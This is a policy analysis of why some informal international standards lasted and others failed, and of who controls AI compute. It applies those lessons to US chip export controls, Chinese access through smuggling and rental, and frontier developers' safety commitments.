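Critics of export controls, including American limits on chip exports to China, object that refusing to sell something gives outsiders a reason to learn to make it. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) makes a related claim, that nuclear controls are out of date. Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary machine tools improved. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as exceptions where the state was bad at running a research programme.

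Other scholars doubt that proliferators manage so well alone. At a Carnegie Endowment event (2010), Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had each written a book on nuclear supply, described how other states, companies and smugglers usually help them. Gheorghe's count also supports the case for controls. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, about one every four years. Two did so from 1975 to 1990, and only one from 1991 to 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up. She attributes the decline to the great powers' growing ability to restrain sellers.

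But Gheorghe deliberately leaves out why states want the bomb, which weakens her count as evidence against Kemp. Kemp observes that most countries with centrifuges chose not to build a weapon, often because they valued good relations with the United States and its partners more. If he is right, the number of nuclear states could have stayed low even if the controls had failed completely. Both can also be right about different decades, since a barrier that mattered in 1976 may have disappeared by 2000.

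India's rocket engines show both the delay and the substitution. In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India *cryogenic* engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, and the technology to make them. The United States said the deal broke the missile rules and imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia agreed to supply only finished engines. India then developed its own engine, which failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014. India would have needed some of those twenty years anyway, because the technology is difficult even with help. The security gain was also doubtful, because cryogenic engines must be fuelled shortly before launch, which makes them poorly suited to missiles, and India was already building solid-fuel missiles.

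## What separates the standards that lasted from those that failed?

Standards lasted when following them was already in each actor's interest, or when others could see a breach and respond without much harm to themselves. This pattern fits most of the sixteen cases below, though some standards survived for decades even though the actors that set them didn't follow them strictly. In the table, "actors" are the states or firms able to break the rule. The years run to 2026 unless a treaty replaced the rule or states dropped it earlier.

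| Standard | Problem | Actors | Can others see a breach? | Sanction | Authors' own conduct | Years in force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships' lights | Coordination | All shipping states | Yes, when ships meet | Collisions, lost lawsuits | Obeyed | 114 (1863–1977) | Held, then became a treaty |
| Three-mile limit | Restraint | All coastal states | Yes | Protests, rarely force | US claimed the shelf in 1945 | About 100, to 1930 | Failed |
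| British load lines | Restraint | All shipping states | Yes, in port | Port inspections | Obeyed after 1890 | 40 (1890–1930) | Spread slowly, then became a treaty |
| Passage rights as custom | Mixed | All coastal states | Yes | Protests, naval voyages | US used them, but blockaded Iran-linked ships | 43 | Mostly held until Iran closed Hormuz |
| No seabed mining without the Authority | Restraint | A few states and firms | Yes | Loss of insurers and buyers (untried) | Treaty members obeyed | 32 | Under American challenge |
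| Air defence zones | Coordination, at little cost | All airlines and air forces | Yes, by radar | Interception | Ignored China's zone | 76 | Held and spread |
| Space debris guidelines | Restraint | A few states, one very large firm | Yes, by tracking | Small fines at home | China broke them in 2007 | 24 | Partly kept |
| Anti-satellite test pledge | Restraint | Four states | Yes | Protests | Obeyed | 4 | No real test yet |
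| Nuclear test moratorium | Restraint | Eight states | Large explosions only | UN sanctions, rivals' tests | Obeyed as far as known | 30 | Held, except for India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea from 2006 |
| SALT II limits | Restraint | Two states | Mostly | The other side stops | Mostly obeyed | 5 (1981–86) | Held until the US dropped them |
| New START caps after expiry | Restraint | Two states | Launchers, not warheads | The other side stops | No known breach | Under 1 | Too early to judge |
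| Code for encounters at sea | Coordination | 21 navies | Yes | None | Chinese ships came dangerously close | 12 | Signals held, safe distances did not |
| Nuclear export guidelines | Restraint | 7 at first, now 48 or more | Rarely | Refusal to supply | Waived a condition for India | 51 | Slowed some buyers |
| Missile export guidelines | Restraint | 7 at first, now 35 or more | Sometimes | American sanctions | US loosened drone limits | 39 | Did not stop outside sellers |
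| Bank capital | Restraint | All states with international banks | With difficulty | Loss of market access | Japan and the EU bent the rules | 38 | Spread widely, often loosely applied |
| Money-laundering rules | Restraint | All states with banks | Laws, but not practice | Costlier foreign banking | Disciplined some members, never a G7 state | 37 | Changed many laws, effect on crime unknown |

How long a standard lasts is a poor guide to its strength. Air defence zones have lasted 76 years but require very little of anyone. The SALT II limits restrained two rivals during an arms build-up, though they lasted only five years.

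### Six conditions and the cases that fit them worst

In theory, a standard is more likely to last if actors benefit from matching what others do, breaches are detected in time, and the number of capable actors is small and stays small. It also helps if someone can deny outsiders something they need, if those who set the standard follow it themselves, and if it sets a limit that anyone can recognise. No case in the table meets all six conditions.

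The rules for ships' lights are the clearest example of a standard that lasted because each actor benefited from matching the others. But the nuclear test moratorium has lasted for thirty years even though any of the nuclear powers might gain by testing alone. A shared interest also does not always produce a common rule. For example, about 26 systems of buoys were in use in 1926.

The best evidence that quick detection helps standards last comes from a treaty. Tanker owners obeyed equipment rules, which inspectors could check in port, far better than limits on what their ships discharged at sea. Quick detection did not save the three-mile limit. Governments announced their wider claims in public, and the limit collapsed because the naval powers did too little about them. Publicity even did some harm in 1930, when delegates at The Hague learned how many states disagreed with the rule.

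It helped the superpowers keep to SALT II that there were only two of them, because each could watch the other and stop complying if the other did. The missile exporters, by contrast, lost sales to a growing number of sellers outside their group. Yet 33 states and thousands of captains adopted the rules on ships' lights, so the number of actors probably matters only when somebody gains by cheating. Even then, having few actors isn't enough, since the New START caps involved only two governments and they still don't seem to have reached a deal.

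Among the clubs that could deny outsiders something, those that controlled access to finance changed the laws of the most countries. Research on economic sanctions suggests a similar pattern. *A meta-analysis of determinants of success and failure of economic sanctions* combines 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018 and finds that sanctions are more likely to succeed against a country that traded heavily with the sender beforehand. The studies' results differ mainly because of their data, methods and authors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. North Korea fits the pattern worst, since it carried out five more nuclear tests after the Security Council first imposed sanctions, but it may have had too little trade to lose.

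Dominant actors that break their own rules give others an excuse to do the same, as Truman did for Latin American governments. But the bank capital standard kept spreading even while Japan and the European Union applied parts of it leniently, because a foreign bank that wants a branch in New York has to satisfy American regulators regardless of what European regulators do. Hypocrisy is therefore likely to do less damage when a rule is a condition of market access than when others follow it by example.

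A clear line leaves less room to argue about what counts as a breach. The rules against money laundering have no such line, because visiting experts must judge whether a government really applies its laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) makes up for this by publishing a grey list of countries that fall short, and the list affects where capital flows. A bank in London can check whether a country is on the list without having to understand that country's financial supervision.

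### The cost of responding

The restraint cases suggest that detecting violations works only if somebody can afford to respond. Detaining an overloaded ship costs the port's government almost nothing, and a bank may even save money by dropping a risky foreign customer. Britain, however, had to keep frigates at sea to defend its trawlers off Iceland, and it gave up each time.

The test moratorium is harder to classify. A nuclear power could punish a breach by resuming its own tests, which would be easy for a government that already wanted to test but hard for one that did not. No other nuclear power resumed testing in response to North Korea's tests, so the moratorium survived partly because the others withheld the punishment that was supposed to protect it.

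This explanation came from looking at the cases, so the same cases cannot confirm it. Six conditions that a case either meets or fails give 64 possible combinations, and sixteen cases can cover at most a quarter of them. Other explanations would fit about as well. The cases are also not independent, because the United States helped write or lead at least ten of the standards. Some of what looks like an effect of dominance in general may be an effect of American power.

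### What the record leaves out

Standards that failed early rarely leave a record. One exception is the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers, which discourages rich countries from hiring them from poor countries that are short of staff. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews about four high-income countries, four years after the code's adoption. Most interviewees saw no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, the same finding as after eleven months. Countries could easily ignore the code without having to defy it. If the table included more codes like this one, informal standards would look weaker.

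Some of the standards that lasted may only have described what states would have done anyway. Goldsmith and Posner made this argument about custom, then extended their scepticism to international law in general in a 2005 book. In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* they maintain that the book "has aged well". Hockett (2006) objected that they ignored decades of research on how norms shape people's preferences. If he is right, a rule can create the interest that later seems to explain it. For example, a government that has not tested a nuclear weapon for thirty years may have few officials left who want to. It is hard to tell from historical cases which view is right, since both predict that states will comply and will say that complying suits them.

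### Informal bodies seldom disappear

Counting organisations instead of famous rules avoids some of these problems. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) identified 149 informal organisations created since 1815. In each, three or more states met repeatedly at a high level without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. Nineteen of them, or 13 per cent, had ended without a replacement, compared with 34 per cent of 528 formal organisations in a separate study.

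Vabulas and Snidal warn that the comparison is biased in favour of informal bodies, which are generally younger and have had less time to die. Their data may also overrepresent bodies that left records. Still, the low death rate is surprising, because an informal body has no staff of its own with jobs to protect. Another 36 informal bodies had become more formal by adding a treaty, a secretariat or both. Those that added both took more than twenty years on average, and Vabulas and Snidal knew of no formal organisation that had become informal.

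But a body can survive while its rules weaken. The missile exporters still meet, although their most powerful member has loosened the limits on drones. Similarly, IBEI, a research institute in Barcelona, writes in its summary of a book by the political scientist Charles Roger that scholars know relatively little about whether informal organisations help solve the problems they address.

Even basic facts about informal bodies depend on how they are defined. Vabulas and Snidal found that they were smaller than formal ones, with an average of 24 members against 37. *The new terrain of global governance*, which counts as informal any international organisation founded on a non-binding text, finds that the two kinds are similar in size and that a third of all operating international organisations are informal.

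Differences in outcome between formal and informal bodies may also have little to do with their form. Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that governments prefer informality when domestic politics makes a formal body unattractive or impossible, or when their negotiators have enough independence to want to keep it. When governments disagree about the form, power helps determine which of them get their choice. An informal body that does well may therefore owe its success to the powerful states that chose it.

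### Do treaties do better?

The broadest evidence on treaties is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. It pooled 199 estimates from 82 of those studies. The evidence covers 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

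A review of treaties found that only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. In these five areas, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The review team had planned its comparisons by policy area and enforcement in a protocol published beforehand, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so the enforcement result is less likely to be a chance finding from trying many comparisons.

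Unexpectedly, the treaties' effects were largest when states signed. Studies of ratification found much smaller effects and studies of entry into force found none, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He takes this as a sign that treaties work by changing what governments regard as normal. If so, an informal standard might achieve much of the same effect through negotiation and a public promise. But governments may also sign when they are already about to change their conduct, in which case the signature did not cause the change.

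There are two reasons to be careful with the review's headline. First, the pooled figures show how clearly an effect stood out in the data, but don't show much about how large it was. The researchers converted every result to a *z-statistic*, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 and an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10 both give a z of 2. Second, a treaty may have had an effect that nobody has measured well, which Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge for some areas.

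*The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) argues that the organisations monitoring human rights abuses have become stricter over time, which hides real improvements. Allowing for this, it finds a positive relationship between ratifying a human rights treaty and complying with it. The article predates the review by five years, but it casts doubt on the kind of study the review relies on.

The finding on enforcement does not prove cause and effect either, because states may accept strict enforcement only when they expect to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, ended nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries outside the treaty, but the main producers also stood to profit from selling substitutes, so it is hard to tell how much the trade restrictions contributed.

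The review suggests that legal force adds little without enforcement, and that an informal standard can sometimes rely on others to enforce it, as the FATF relies on banks. Treaties often have to do the same. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, notes that many international bodies cannot enforce rules directly and may have to rely on governments or other institutions. The review does not compare treaties with informal standards for the same problem, so it does not show which work better.

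### Should those who bear a rule have a say in it?

Critics of standards written by a few powerful states argue on moral grounds that those burdened by a rule should have a say in making it. Outsiders have no say in a standard that dominant actors write for everyone, so the critics consider it illegitimate even if its content is sensible. They also predict that such a standard will not last, because power always shifts eventually and outsiders will resist the standard once they are strong enough.

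Few people would reject the first premise outright, but a "say" can mean several things. A treaty gives each state the strongest kind, the right to refuse. *Why I stopped believing in customary international law* compares treaties to contracts for this reason, and finds custom much harder to explain to students. A vote gives a state less, because it can be outvoted, and consultation gives it less still. Even when governments have a full say, the fishermen or bank customers who bear the burden may be left out.

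Outsiders have more say in some cases than in others. The UN General Assembly endorsed the guidelines on space debris, while many countries on the grey list had no part in writing the rules experts used to judge them. According to *The origins of informality*, a review of Roger's book, it is unclear whether powerful members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, will dictate which informal organisations come next.

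Some evidence supports the prediction that states are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. Most former colonies that inherited the three-mile limit abandoned it after independence. Research on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty may help explain this. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* argues that negotiation and ratification give rules a credibility and legitimacy that help governments carry them out. However, the new coastal states also wanted their fish and oil, and might have rejected a narrow limit even if they had helped to write it. The United States had a large say in the Law of the Sea convention and still refused to join. A proper test would compare two equally burdensome rules, only one of which gave outsiders a say.

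Defenders of informal standards reply that waiting for everyone's consent can mean having no rule. Governments took more than fifty years to agree on the width of territorial waters, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still isn't in force after thirty years. The same difficulty affects newer problems. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls treaties the strongest tool for making companies screen synthetic DNA orders, but says governments will probably struggle to agree in the present political climate.

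This reply is persuasive when outsiders would also be worse off without a rule. Countries with only one or two satellites, for example, also need clear orbits. It is weaker when the rule protects the lead of the countries that wrote it, as the test moratorium partly does, because outsiders might then reasonably prefer to wait. It is also a better reason for starting without some countries than for continuing to exclude them. The Basel Committee admitted Brazil, China and India in 2009, more than twenty years after its first capital standard, and they could then help write the next one.

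## Who has the capacity to set standards for AI compute?

The United States has roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has about 10 per cent. The American government and a few American companies therefore have more capacity than anyone else to set standards for compute, although they depend on suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Their large lead in chips has so far given them a lead of only months in AI capabilities.

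### Why compute is easier to control than software

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute comes from chips, and a chip can be in only one place. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that only a few companies make these chips, and that governments can count them, withhold them and detect large clusters of them.

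The largest clusters are also becoming harder to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Nobody could assemble such a machine quickly, because new chip factories take years to build. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in May 2026 that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute. CNAS thinks this gives the United States more leverage.

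The number of chips companies own does not show how they use them. The research group Epoch AI measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Much of the rest is used to choose advertisements, run finished models for customers or do other work that a limit on training would not affect.

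### From Dutch machines to rented chips

The supply chain starts with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make processors for nearly all the leading designers and also does most of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. That memory is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacked chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

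| Stage | Leading companies | Country | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Only maker of EUV machines |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Make most high-bandwidth memory |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Makes most leading AI processors |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, against 0.9 million for Huawei |
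| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | United States | Owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Supply most of the compute that independent developers use |

Nvidia has serious rivals in the United States. Google designs its own chips with Broadcom, which shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google was also the largest single owner of AI compute at the end of 2025, with about a quarter of the world's total. By then, the combined share of the five largest American owners had risen from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

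OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. A frontier developer can therefore be dominant in training while depending on chips rented from other companies.

ASML and TSMC could each halt most production of advanced AI chips, but doing so would ruin them, and they cannot see what buyers run on the hardware. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments can restrict exports, but both rely on the United States for their defence. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the United States also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, including some made by ASML and TSMC. American influence over the chip supply chain therefore comes partly from owning and designing chips and partly from broader military and legal power, which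 other dominant actors may not have.

### How big is each country's share?

The answer depends on whether one counts where chips are, who owns them or who uses them.

| Measure | United States | China | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new AI compute ended up, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Smuggled and rented chips |
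| Known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Systems missing from the dataset |
| Chinese access by any route, April 2026 | – | About 14% | – |

The first row of figures comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures are based on customs and production records and are probably the best guide to where compute is located. The American share is still rising and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number over the whole period, but its chips were weaker.

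The Chinese figures are much less certain than the American ones. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their own data on Chinese systems as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its 90 per cent range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9 to 24 per cent of the world's total. A separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need, came to nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims to be right only within a factor of ten.

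No plausible correction would put China ahead. But a limit on training has to cover anyone able to exceed it, and even by the lowest estimate, China has far more compute than the 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster when it opened in 2024. Colossus was then one of the largest clusters in the world.

### Export controls as a unilateral standard

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts the original rule. The rule is American law, but companies in countries that had no part in writing it also follow it. It restricts who can have the chips but not what their owners train with them, so its record is evidence about controlling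 an input and little evidence of whether anyone would accept a limit on training.

Nvidia soon designed around the rule, because each threshold BIS set was precise enough for engineers to know exactly what they could still sell. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data with each other more slowly. BIS banned those in October 2023 by changing what it measured. Nvidia then produced the H20, with about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but plenty of memory bandwidth, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them, according to ChinaTalk. The H20 was poor for training but very good for running finished models.

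The United States needed Japan and the Netherlands to join its restrictions on chipmaking equipment, since ASML and Japanese toolmakers could have replaced American suppliers. The three governments reportedly reached an understanding in January 2023, without publishing a text, and Japan and the Netherlands issued their own restrictions that year. American pressure helped, but the allies' rules also influenced American ones. In October 2023 BIS restricted more equipment, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls an apparent attempt at parity with the Japanese and Dutch rules. The three countries' rules still differ enough that American senators have proposed compelling both allies to match American restrictions. BIS extended its own controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024), and memory has since become Huawei's worst shortage.

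The American government has set standards less consistently than these steps suggest. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025), and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Washington required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and relented in July. In November, during a trade truce with China, it suspended for a year a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

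In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against selling China the H200, a better chip than the H20, with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States and show that buyers have safeguards against misuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

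China showed little interest in conditional access, even though it should have given China less reason to build substitutes. China had already restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that H200 shipments stalled while Beijing promoted domestic chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. It is risky to depend on a supplier that has changed its terms several times in three years, and Beijing also had industrial reasons to refuse.

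### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The requirement still did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips in other companies' data centres.

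BIS released a rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, the American measure of computing power, or about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the other terms. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

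The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had backed a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not enacted the bill. Unusually, the Commerce Department also disclosed in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule.

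Enforcement is just as doubtful. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the rule a landmark but notes that it does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. BIS will decide each application but has not said what factors it will weigh.

### Smuggling, rental and Huawei

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI used indictments and press reports to trace chips that left legitimate supply chains, which gave about 530,000, and separately estimated how many chips Chinese dealers sold, which gave about 700,000.

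The agreement between the tracing and dealer estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share some cases and the dealer estimate draws on earlier work by CNAS. The tracing estimate also assumes that the public learns of about a quarter of smuggling, a guess Epoch AI based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion. If the public learned of 80 per cent, the estimated total would be far lower.

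The large scale of smuggling is harder to dispute. American prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

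Renting may have mattered more than smuggling for the best models. In November, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute it could use to train frontier models, because rented chips are newer and sit in larger clusters. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training at all. It now cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading Chinese models. China can only rent or smuggle these chips.

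Making its own chips is a slower way for China to get around the controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, with less than 4 per cent of the combined computing power. It attributes the gap mainly to memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028, and smuggling in ten times the domestic memory supply would raise it to only about 11 per cent that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also forecasts that Huawei's share will fall, to 2 per cent by 2027.

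These forecasts support the view that denying China advanced chips has not yet led it to produce an adequate substitute. But much of Huawei's recent output used TSMC processors and South Korean memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. This reliance on foreign parts makes Huawei's past capacity look greater than it was and may make its present weakness look worse than it is. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is also the wrong measure for a limit on training. Its 2026 chips are equivalent on paper to 880,000 H100s, more than eight times xAI's original cluster, though many of them are better suited to running models than training them.

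### How quickly do followers catch up?

The American lead in AI models is far smaller than the lead in chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers but are only 6.5 months ahead. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber skills.

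Part of the explanation is that training a model to a given level of performance takes less compute over time. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved roughly every eight months, with a range of five to 14. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about four times a year.

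For a rough calculation using these rates, suppose a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute and gets every efficiency gain immediately. Suppose also that its compute grows 2.5-fold each year, the rate at which world sales of AI computing power have been growing.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 23 months |
| 2.8 times | 17 months |
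| 5.3 times | 13 months |

Even at the fastest rate, the follower would be further behind than the tests indicate. The Institute for Progress similarly estimates that the compute gap alone would produce a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the difference between that estimate and the smaller gap on tests to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. China has denied accusations that its companies do this improperly. Tests may also overstate the abilities of followers that prepare for them. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, had significantly weaker cyber skills than the newest American models.

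The cause of the short lag matters for anyone hoping to set a limit alone. If followers mainly copy, they would catch up with leaders that had stopped, but their progress should then slow because they would have nobody to copy. If more efficient training is the main cause, followers would pass the limit at nearly full speed. Efficiency gains also loosen any limit stated as a fixed amount of compute. If efficiency improves 2.8 times a year, a developer could get the same capability from about an eighth of the compute after two years.

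### What governments decide and what companies decide

Governments control borders, territory and the law. The US government can refuse export licences, and it could pass a law limiting domestic training, since most of the relevant data centres belong to American companies. The Chinese government can limit training by its own developers and can also refuse imports, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip. The Dutch government can stop ASML from selling a machine, but it has no authority over the models that others train on chips made with it.

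Companies decide most of what happens inside those boundaries. Nvidia chooses what to design and which customers to supply first when chips are scarce, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft choose how much compute to rent out and to whom. Developers choose the size of a training run and whether to release the model for anyone to download. The cloud companies also hold information that governments lack. None of the four largest American ones would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute served Chinese customers.

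Either Nvidia or the government can act first. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, while the Commerce Department was still investigating. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later accused Commerce of being late to restrict those sales, and that President Trump suggested Commerce may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over the affair in November, and within about two weeks Trump had successfully pressed the board to reinstate him. The government can evidently influence who runs the most important chip company, but its departments disagree about what they want from the company.

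Five companies that own 71 per cent of the compute could in principle refuse to host training runs above an agreed size, without waiting for any government. They would have to enforce the limit on their customers and, in the case of Google and Meta, on themselves. Such an agreement might count as collusion under American competition law unless the government approved it. A Chinese developer with enough Huawei chips in China could exceed the limit with only the Chinese government's permission.

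## Which informal standards for AI training exist, and have they held?

No current informal standard limits the size of a training run. The existing standards require frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, to write safety plans, test their models or report to a government. Most of the large American developers have done so. Some companies also promised to stop if their safeguards fell short. That promise could have limited training, but Anthropic, which made it first, withdrew it in February 2026.

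### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk, such as help with building biological weapons, would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

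In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the twenty signatories. The twelve included the largest American developers but none of the Chinese signatories. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished its framework six months later. The count understates compliance, because the eight signatories without published frameworks trained few of the most capable models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, which train some of China's best models, never signed.

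Each company chooses its own thresholds, so there is no common threshold for a rival or a government to check. Publishing a framework is also easy, and a better test is whether a company follows it when rushed. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the safety results only weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused it in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them, not that it was free to ignore them, which is mild evidence that it regarded them as rules.

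Some frameworks also let a developer relax its requirements in response to what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Restraint that depends on what others do can be stable, as it was for a while under SALT II, but that involved only two governments, each monitoring the other's missiles. With a dozen or more AI developers, one release without adequate safeguards could give all the others grounds to relax their own.

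### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards lagged behind their abilities, regardless of what competitors did. In May 2025, just before it first applied its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders it had to guard against when protecting its models from theft.

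Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Instead, the company promised regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals. It also listed measures it thought the whole industry should take but that it would not take alone.

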